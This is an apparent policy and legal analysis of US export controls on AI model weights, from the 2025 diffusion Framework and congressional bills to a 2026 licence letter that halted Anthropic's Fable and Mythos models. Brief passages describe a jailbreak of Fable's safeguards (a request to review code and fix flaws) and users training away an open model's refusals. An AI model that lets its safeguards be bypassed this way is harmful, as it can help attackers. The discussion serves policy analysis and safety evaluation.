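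Weights under American jurisdiction did not always need a licence. A French company that trained a controlled model near Paris could have used the allied exception to store a copy in Germany if it met the security conditions. A company from the United Arab Emirates that trained a similar model in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in India, and could have expected a refusal. A Chinese developer would also have needed a licence to pass its closed weights to another company in Shanghai, though it is hard to see how BIS would have learned of the transfer or punished it.

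The bureau also tried to regulate foreign developers through cloud providers. A provider in the United States that helped a company from outside the allied list train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply for one.

Any of these foreign developers could have avoided American licensing by publishing the weights. For a company in Abu Dhabi that wanted its model in Indian data centres, an open release would have been legally simpler than a private sale.

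### Three ways out of the control

Two notes to the entry set out which models it did not control. Note 1 excluded published weights, which were already outside the regulations under the general exclusion. More usefully, it also excluded private models that a company had built by training published weights a little further. Note 2 excluded closed models less capable than the best open ones, on the reasoning that nobody has a reason to steal a closed model if they can download a better one.

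A closed model needs a licence if its training used at least 10^26 operations and also reached the threshold in Note 2, which is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The Note 2 threshold can't be higher than the number of operations the published model's developer used, since that amount was enough, but it may be lower if the developer trained inefficiently or if methods have improved since.

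Whether a private model built on published weights is controlled depends on the amount of additional training. Several law firms gave the limit as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25. The percentage limit is 25 percent of N, the number of operations defined in Note 2.

The difference between the two fixed figures would have affected almost nobody. In January 2025 a company could have trained the largest Llama 3.1 model for another 6.2 × 10^25 operations before the total reached 10^26. Once N reaches 10^26, a quarter of it is at least 2.5 × 10^25, so the percentage sets the limit whichever fixed figure is correct.

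Suppose a company has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no published model comes close. The company needs a licence, or an exception, to send the weights abroad. Then another developer, in any country, publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. Whether the closed model still needs a licence depends on N, the number of operations a competent developer would need to match the new model. If N is 5 × 10^26, the closed model no longer needs a licence, because it was trained with fewer operations than that, but if N is 2.5 × 10^26, it still does.

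| Private model | Total operations | Before the publication | After it, if N is 5 × 10^26 | After it, if N is 2.5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closed model | 3 × 10^26 | Licence | Free | Licence |
| The closed model, fine-tuned with 2 × 10^25 more | 3.2 × 10^26 | Licence | Free | Licence |
| The published model, trained further with 10^26 more | 6 × 10^26 | Does not exist yet | Free | Licence |
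| The published model, trained further with 1.5 × 10^26 more | 6.5 × 10^26 | Does not exist yet | Licence | Licence |

The third row is odd. If N is 5 × 10^26, a company may add up to 1.25 × 10^26 operations to the published model, keep the result private and send it anywhere that other rules allow. The result may well be better than any published model. A rival that trained an equally good model from scratch, with the same total of 6.25 × 10^26 operations, would need a licence. Adding a quarter of N can also improve a model a lot. In late 2024, extra training that taught models to reason through problems made them much better at mathematics and programming, and outside estimates suggest it took a small fraction of the computation used in the original training.

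Note 2 tests compute, but the Bureau of Industry and Security presented it to the public as a test of capability. Its press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), said that closed models "less powerful" than the best open model were not controlled, even above 10^26 operations.

The two tests can give different results when an open developer is very efficient. DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Suppose a less efficient company had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that was worse than V3. The test in the press release would have exempted that model, but the wording of Note 2 would not, because the company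 had used far more operations than it takes to match V3.

An exporter could classify its own model, rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling, which would have been wise in a case like this one. The comparison in the first section found that public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than private tests do. An aggregate of widely used benchmarks would therefore tend to put N too high and release from control closed models that were still ahead.

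### Why BIS left published weights alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was following its general practice of not requiring licences for published material. But it had departed from that practice for encryption and gun files, and it evidently considered doing so again for model weights, because it spent most of a page explaining why it decided not to.

Some of BIS's reasons for exempting published weights concerned the state of the technology. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a control on open weights above that threshold would have applied to no existing model. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and closed developers had kept their best algorithms secret.

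BIS also thought that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and to work on defences against cyberattacks. Small companies use them for products that leading developers lack the expertise to build, and BIS gave the example of translation apps. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model for dangers without asking its developer. The weights of a closed model can be fully used only by the developer, people who negotiate access, and anyone who steals them.

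BIS limited nearly all of this reasoning to the present. Open models were less powerful "currently", the benefits were greater "for now", and the government was "not today" imposing controls. BIS also repeated NTIA's commitment to monitor the risks and act if they grew. The argument about benefits would still apply to stronger models, but the others would lapse once a developer published a model above 10^26 operations that matched the closed frontier. In January 2025, the rule therefore permitted an open developer's next release but gave little assurance about the one after that.

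### Did the exemption defeat the control?

At first glance, the exemption seems self-defeating. BIS would presumably have stopped a developer from providing one secured copy of a strong model to a hospital group in Mumbai, but not from publishing the weights for anyone to download, including the Chinese army.

The best reply is that BIS was worried about theft and diversion, which are problems only for developers who want to keep their weights private. In January 2025 the companies with the strongest models guarded them closely because they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and wanted to sell access. None was likely to publish its best model to avoid applying for a licence. The exemption was therefore irrelevant to these companies, and the rule could still keep their weights out of poorly secured facilities abroad.

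This is persuasive for American companies, but it makes the control depend on a commercial habit. It also explains less about the foreign developers whom the direct product rule covered. A company that wants its model used widely, and earns little from selling access, gives up less by publishing. Under the rule, such a company could have applied for an American licence, which it could expect BIS to refuse, or published the weights without needing permission. If anything, the licence requirement on closed weights would have encouraged publication, which is not among the four outcomes set out at the start.

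A separate problem with Note 2 is that each control would last only until open models caught up. If open models trail by four to eight months, as they did in the first half of 2026, a closed model's weights would be worth controlling for about that long. BIS presented such a delay as useful because it would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and developers time to work on safety measures, before the weights spread. A few months of testing has some value, but the bureau's own account of the danger seems to call for much more, since in that account a terrorist group with a copy of the weights can use them indefinitely.

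The US government also could not control when the delay ended, because a laboratory in Hangzhou could have freed American companies from the licence requirement by publishing a strong enough model. But the alternative would have been to keep requiring licences for closed models that were no better than those anyone could download for free, which would have burdened American companies and protected nothing. It seems fairer to say that foreign open models limited what the control could achieve, and that the exemption reflected this. The charge is stronger for American open models, since BIS could have required licences for those before they were first uploaded and chose not to.

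### Could a licence for closed weights chill open ones?

The opposite complaint was that the rule endangered openness despite exempting open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 comments on the Framework by mid-May 2025. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued in its comment that any licence for weights would discourage openness.

Publishing weights required no licence, so any chilling effect on open releases would have been indirect, and most likely to occur before publication. In 2022 about a thousand researchers from dozens of countries produced BLOOM, an open model trained in France. If a similar group had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on American-designed chips, it would have needed a licence to send unfinished versions to members at Indian or Brazilian universities, unless it published those versions too. A company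 would also have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to safety testers in those countries before an open release.

The framework would have restricted partial releases more than fully open ones, because the exclusion covers only material that people may pass on freely. When Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, it sent the weights to researchers who applied for them, on non-commercial terms, and someone leaked them within about a week. For a model above the threshold, each transfer in a release like this would have been an export that needed a licence or an exception, while posting the weights for everyone would have needed neither. A developer unsure whether its model was safe to publish would have lost its most cautious option short of keeping the model closed.

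Uncertainty about the exemption could also reasonably have led companies to keep their plans flexible by not promising to publish weights. A developer decides to build a large open model a year or more before releasing it, and the bureau had said explicitly that the exemption might not last. The rule had already created a licence requirement, a classification number and a threshold for closed weights, so extending them to open ones would take only a short amendment.

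BIS could have replied by pointing to the threshold of 10^26 operations, which no open model had reached. In January 2025, therefore, no open developer needed a licence at any stage, even to send unfinished weights abroad. Small groups were furthest from the threshold. Companies from allied countries could have shared unfinished weights among themselves under the exception if they met the security conditions. The bureau had also taken specific steps to protect people who fine-tune open models, which it had no need to do if it wanted to discourage them.

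Cato's objection therefore seems weak as a description of how the rule would have affected open releases in 2025, but it is stronger as a warning about gated releases and about how a later administration might use the same regulatory mechanism. There is no record of how developers would have behaved under the rule, because BIS told its officials in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

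## 2024 to spring 2026: bills to control open weights and the withdrawal of the Framework

Two bills in Congress would have gone further than the Framework. In May 2024, eight months before the Framework appeared, four House members introduced a bill that would have let BIS require export licenses for open weights as well as closed ones. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill to ban almost all exchange of AI technology with China. Neither bill has become law. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department withdrew the Framework, and the White House began encouraging American companies to publish their models.

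### The ENFORCE Act

The House bill's two Republican and two Democratic sponsors thought export law had a gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee warned that a leading American company could sell China its most powerful system without applying for a licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bipartisan Bill Could Expand BIS Export Control Authority for AI* (2024). The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, said BIS could stop exports of advanced chips but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The law firm Snell & Wilmer took a similar view in *The ENFORCE Act*.

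As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, would have given the President power over "covered" AI systems, including their weights. Its definition set no compute threshold and included any system that posed a serious risk to national security, with or without safeguards. Its examples were help with weapons, automated hacking and evasion of human control, which NTIA's study also considered two months later. The definition also covered systems that someone could foreseeably modify to do these things, and systems that performed as well as models in which such abilities had appeared unexpectedly. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write its own definition, and the bill's definition would have applied in the meantime.

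Under the Framework, a strong open model from any country could exempt weaker closed models from the licence requirement. The ENFORCE Act had no such mechanism, so an American model could have remained covered even after a Chinese laboratory published an equally dangerous one.

The bill would have let the President decide whether to require licences for exports of covered systems, "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". Its passage alone would not have made public downloads illegal, and the text did not mention publication. But published weights are an example of items not subject to control, since BIS's regulations exclude them. The President could therefore probably have required a licence for a first upload without waiting for BIS to rewrite the exclusion.

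The ENFORCE Act would also have amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most American sanctions. Presidents may not use IEEPA to block exports of information, such as books and films, unless certain older export laws control them. The bill would have replaced the reference to those laws with one to ECRA's licensing section, including the new powers. This was partly a technical update, because Congress had repealed most of the older law in 2018. But it would also have prevented developers whose weights needed a licence under the bill from relying on IEEPA's protection for information.

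The licence requirement would have applied to US persons anywhere in the world whose work might support the development, use or maintenance of a covered system. An American engineer at Mistral in Paris might have needed a licence to help prepare an open release, but a Chinese laboratory with no American staff would have been unaffected.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* defended the bill as a clarification that imposed no controls itself and dealt with exports to foreign entities of concern. It was right that the bill imposed no controls itself, but the introduced text was broader than the paper described. The text had no limit on destinations and would have allowed a licence requirement for Britain as well as China.

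The bill set no penalties, so ECRA's would have applied. A wilful violator can face 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed maximum of more than $300,000 per violation, whichever is higher. The fixed maximum would have applied to free downloads because they have no transaction value. It is unclear whether officials could have counted every download as a separate violation.

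The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Later that month BIS weakened the argument for new authority by adding closed weights to the control list under the existing statute. Whether the statute allowed this is still untested, because BIS never enforced the entry and no exporter had reason to challenge it.

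### Hawley's bill to separate American and Chinese AI

Senator Josh Hawley introduced his bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, mentioned DeepSeek's low cost and the fall in American technology shares that followed.

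The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban the export of AI technology and intellectual property to China, and their import from China, starting 180 days after enactment. Both bans cover anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. The definitions list hard drives, operating systems and computer memory, and include any copyrighted work, so on a literal reading the bill would bar an American publisher from selling a statistics textbook in China.

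Unlike the ENFORCE Act, this bill would probably make an unrestricted public download a prohibited export as soon as the ban took effect. It uses ECRA's definition of "export", which covers sending an item out of the country in any manner, and it has no exception for published material. BIS's exclusion would not automatically help, because it limits BIS's own regulations and this ban would come directly from Congress. An American company could still legally send weights to France, but posting them publicly would make them available in China too. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations and might accept blocking Chinese internet addresses as sufficient, though that would not stop someone in France from uploading the files again.

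The import ban more directly targets the model that prompted the bill. The bill does not specify whether a download counts as an import. If it does, Americans could no longer legally obtain DeepSeek's weights. The ban has no exception for testing, so even work like CAISI's study of GLM-5.2, which began with a download of Chinese weights, might need a change in the law.

Violations of either trade ban would carry ECRA's penalties. A separate part of the bill would forbid Americans to conduct AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies, or to transfer research information to them. An American programmer who helped Alibaba's engineers fix a fault in Qwen, for example, could be fined up to $1 million, and an organisation up to $100 million. Violators would also lose federal contracts, licences and grants, and the government could sue them for three times its damages. The bill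 would also make the offence an aggravated felony under immigration law, which can lead to deportation for non-citizens.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill could stifle innovation and damage the American technical lead it was supposed to protect. The bill's broad definitions support their argument, because a law against sending China the strongest American models would not need to cover textbooks or a shared fix to open-source software.

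The Senate has not acted on the bill. It went to the Judiciary Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. Like the ENFORCE Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

In September 2025 Hawley took a different approach, introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations before deployment, which would presumably include publishing their weights. Because the bill is not an export control and treats foreign and American users alike, it avoids the problem of licensing an export that has no named recipient.

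### Should controls extend to open weights?

Supporters of control point out that a foreign army can download an open model for free and adapt it in private. Without one, it would have to buy access to a closed model, steal the files or train its own. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to process military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. The episode is good evidence that military researchers will use what is available, but they may have gained little from this model, which was small and already out of date.

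Because a user can train away a model's refusals, an assessment of an open model has to consider what the model could do without them. OpenAI tried to do this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as useful as possible for biological threats and for hacking. The retrained model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider high-risk in those fields, though it might have been slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI decided that it could release the models. A supporter of licensing could accept the experiment but object that OpenAI both ran the test and decided what result was acceptable.

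Some abilities may be harder to restore. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method is less useful against someone who can find that information elsewhere. The result still suggests that a regulator could sometimes ask for a weaker release instead of refusing one.

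The strongest reason for a review before publication is that release can't be undone. Officials who wrongly hold a model back can approve it later, after a delay of some months, but they can't correct a wrongful approval. This is a good reason to test a model whose abilities nobody yet knows. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a model that resembles ones already online, because those would still be available.

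The effect of a control therefore depends on how soon someone else would publish a comparable model. In the first half of 2026 the best closed models were four to eight months ahead of the best open ones, so stopping an American company from publishing its best model might have gained about that much time. Stopping it from publishing a model weaker than GLM-5.2 would have gained nothing, since anyone could download GLM-5.2. A control would have done the most good if a leading American company had intended to publish its best model, but these companies kept their best models private and none seemed to be planning to release them.

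Opponents add that a control would take useful tools from the researchers, small companies and network defenders BIS had in mind when it exempted published weights. This conflicts somewhat with the objection about foreign substitutes. If Chinese models are good enough to make an American control pointless, they are also good enough for much of the research it would disrupt. Organisations that cannot use Chinese models, such as many defence contractors, would lose the most. An import ban like Hawley's would extend that loss to everyone in the United States.

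The objection about influence, by contrast, gets stronger as the substitutes improve. A government or company that builds on another country's open model depends on the model's developer for the next version and inherits the developer's choices about languages and politically sensitive answers. The makers of SEA-LION, Singapore's national model, used models from Meta and Google for earlier versions, then built one on Qwen. American law did not restrict those open weights, so export controls did not cause the change, but controls would have left the makers with fewer American models to choose from.

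Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a related complaint about the Framework's limits on chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quoted him telling senators that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. Microsoft sells AI services abroad, so his warning deserves some caution. But it fits open weights better than chips, because in 2025 buyers had few alternatives to American chips but already had good Chinese models.

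On this evidence, a general control on American open weights would be hard to justify while stronger Chinese ones are freely available. There is a better case for reviewing a model that is clearly ahead of everything published, especially in biology or hacking, provided officials have to decide quickly. The ENFORCE Act could have supported such a review, but its text would not have limited officials to reviews of that kind.

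### How the Framework ended

The Commerce Department withdrew the Framework in May 2025 for reasons that had little to do with weights. The department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Officials also objected that it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier partners. Nvidia and other chipmakers had opposed the Framework, and the European Commission welcomed its withdrawal.

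The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told enforcement staff not to apply it. The bureau said it would later publish a regulation to formalise the rescission, so the many reports at the time that described the rule as rescinded were premature. The bureau described the rescission as "announced" on its web page but "initiated" in the PDF version of the same announcement.

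Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the Framework was still legally in effect. The Commerce Department had told GAO the same, explaining that it had only begun to rescind the Framework, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete.

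GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the Framework was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send new rules to both houses of Congress before they take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject them by a special procedure. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that the policy was definitive and applied to every company, and that no draft or consultation suggested it was provisional. GAO cannot order the department to enforce the Framework, so exporters noticed little difference.

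The Framework's formal status still mattered to cautious lawyers. A company that sent controlled weights abroad without a licence in 2025 was technically breaking the regulations. BIS had promised not to act, but a later administration might have broken that promise, though the company could have cited BIS's announcement in its defence. Publishing the weights did not carry this risk.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House's regulatory review office a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The government's regulatory agenda described the project as rescinding "portions" of the Framework and creating a more streamlined way to export American AI, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later, and the review office announced the withdrawal on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility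 Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Framework on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, with immediate effect. The interim rule that did this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mainly about chips, and it confirmed that BIS had never enforced the Framework. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed ECCN 4E091, the allied-country exception, and the foreign direct product rule for weights made abroad, all of which had remained in the regulations until then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a few of the Framework's chip provisions survived, including the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for advanced computing.

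Closed weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the control list. They presumably fall into the catch-all class, EAR99, whose items need no licence for most destinations. The exclusion for published material is older than the Framework and did not depend on it.

The hypothetical developer who wanted to store weights in a Brazilian firm's data centre would probably have been refused a licence under the Framework. Now the developer could probably send the weights without a licence, but the firm's supplier would need one for new advanced chips. The November rule requires licences for those chips in Brazil and four Asian countries unless the recipient is American-owned.

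The same rule restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Congress has considered but not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of peak speed for three months, those chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 70% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule could make a Chinese developer's next model harder to train, but it does not regulate what the developer does with finished weights.

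### Promoting American open models

The White House had begun to favour open weights long before November 2026. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government create a supportive environment for open models, while leaving each developer to decide whether to publish. The plan gave practical reasons: start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them on their own machines, and academics need weights for careful experiments. The White House also wanted American open models to become standards in business and research worldwide.

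The White House saw foreign users of American AI as potential customers who might otherwise choose a Chinese model, while the sponsors of the ENFORCE Act had seen them as a possible danger. The two views are compatible if the government restricts only exceptionally dangerous models and encourages the rest, but the plan did not say when a model would be too dangerous to encourage.

The recommended measures were modest, including better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses that wanted to adopt open models. None of them would change the incentives of a company that expected to recover its training costs by selling access.

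The companies' next actions suggest that commercial plans mattered more. OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks after the plan, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced an open model in March. A week after the plan, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, although the company had been the most prominent American publisher of large open models.

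The American AI Exports Program of April 2026 uses a stronger incentive. It offers government backing to help American companies sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications, but it excludes Chinese open-weight models. A company that wants this support must combine American chips with an American or other acceptable model, even if Qwen is the best free model for the customer's language.

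The exclusion is much narrower than Hawley's import ban, because it is only a condition of government help. An American company can still sell chips to the same customer, who can then download Qwen separately. The exclusion's effect will also depend on whether officials apply it to derivatives such as K2 Think, which comes from the United Arab Emirates but is built on Qwen. If they do, some foreign partners would have to replace the model they already use before joining a package.

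## June to November 2026: the US licence letter to Anthropic and what it implies for open weights

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. This was the first time the US government had enforced an export control on access to an AI model. Anthropic keeps the weights of both models private, so the order did not concern an open release, but the department relied on powers that it might also use against a developer preparing to publish weights.

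### From the letter of 12 June to Fable's return

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, "wherever located". This requirement covered transfers to foreign engineers on Anthropic's own staff in the United States.

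Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans, but it could not tell which of its users were American. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company said it was not technically feasible to block only foreigners at short notice. It switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that it needs a licence for named exports without issuing a public rule. BIS had sent such letters before, mostly about chips. In April 2025 one stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The government reversed its position that July without publishing any document, according to the National Law Review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*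 explains that these letters usually concern sales to particular customers and often precede a public rule. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described only verbally a jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reported both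 accounts and considered the facts unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to American organisations, named in an annex, that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing its models.

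OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day and initially gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports that OpenAI limited access at the government's request. No licence letter to OpenAI has become public, so OpenAI may have agreed simply because Anthropic had received one.

Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained available only to approved American institutions. It is unclear what kept Mythos restricted. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that the government had rescinded the directive, but S&P Global described a partial reversal. The remaining limits could have come from the licence requirement or from an agreement between Anthropic and the government.

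At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that an American power to switch off models overnight would damage the economies that build on them and the American companies that sell them. Published weights cannot be switched off this way, so the episode gave foreign customers a new reason to prefer them.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

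The main difficulty with section 4817 is procedural. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that, in their view, the section requires before officials identify a technology as emerging (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process that BIS uses for licence applications. That may be true of letters in general, but it does not explain how the department identified these two models as an emerging technology.

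The letter is hard to justify under section 744.22 because that rule concerns intelligence services in a handful of countries, while the letter would also stop a Canadian programmer from using a chatbot. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual grounds for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement. The department could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account from another country, as Anthropic's inability to check nationality shows. This reply is reasonable as security policy, but it would turn a rule about a few countries into a power over exports to everyone.

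It is also uncertain whether the models count as "technology". The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name one. ECCN 4E091, the Framework's entry for closed weights, was still in the regulations in June and would have avoided this problem. But the administration had promised not to enforce it, and it covered only the weight files, so it would not have stopped a foreign customer from using Fable through an API.

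### Does answering a prompt export the model?

When a customer uses Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches the same conclusion from the deemed export rule, which covers only the "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Fable's users never see its weights or design.

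The essay predicts that the department will argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. American officials have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from a program's object code to something like its source code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. Distillation may be more practical than this kind of reverse engineering, but that makes access more dangerous without showing that it reveals the weights.

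Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explained how to use a hacking tool that already needed an export licence, the explanation might need one too. An essay in Just Security makes a similar argument about missile guidance code, which a foreign user might obtain from an American model without having its weights. This theory would support filtering particular answers much better than it would support a ban on all use, since nobody would think of controlling the large majority of answers.

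In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is fair but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and only the House had passed this one. The bill would change little for open models. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so BIS could not use the bill to stop a cloud company from letting foreigners use a published model, although it could regulate their remote use of the chips the model runs on.

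### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product with Fable, and the shutdown cut off its programmers in Canada. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set aside the directive.

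Legion argued in its complaint that the directive exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and the emergency powers statute IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no entry on the control list covers access to a model in the cloud. Anthropic did not join the case, and Legion had dropped it by 7 July because Fable was available again.

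No judge therefore ruled on whether access is an export or whether section 744.22 can support a worldwide requirement. The next company to receive a letter would have to argue both questions from the beginning, and the government could get what it wanted and lift the control before a court decided.

A developer who sued over an open release would have a harder time getting quick relief than Anthropic would have had. If a judge had suspended the Anthropic directive and a higher court had later restored it, Anthropic could have switched Fable off again. But if a judge let a developer publish weights, no court could undo the release, so an appeal would be pointless. Most judges would probably want to keep the weights private while the case continued, even if they doubted that the letter was lawful.

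### A letter sent before publication

If an American company announced that in ten days it would publish the weights of a model about as capable as Mythos 5, a letter could easily arrive before the release. Lutnick's came three days after Anthropic's launch, and Kessler says BIS does not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off on one. Some open developers do give that much warning. Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and OpenAI announced gpt-oss about four months ahead. A company that posted the weights and the announcement together would give BIS no time to send a letter before the release.

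The letter would probably also be easier to justify than the one to Anthropic. The main objections apply differently to the two cases:

| Objection to a letter | Access to Fable or Mythos through an API | A planned open release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaves the country | Strong, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers | Weak, because the files themselves go abroad |
| A worldwide rule is too broad for a risk from a few countries | Strong, because a provider can try to block those countries | Weaker, because anyone there could obtain a copy |
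| Officials skipped the process for identifying an emerging technology | Applies | Applies |
| Published material is outside the regulations | Weak, because Anthropic has not published the weights | Strong, once the company has posted them |

Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, because they are the technology itself. The government's complaint about Fable's safeguards would also apply to open models. If one narrow jailbreak justified a licence requirement for Fable, an equally capable open model would warrant one as soon as it was released, because any user could train its safeguards away.

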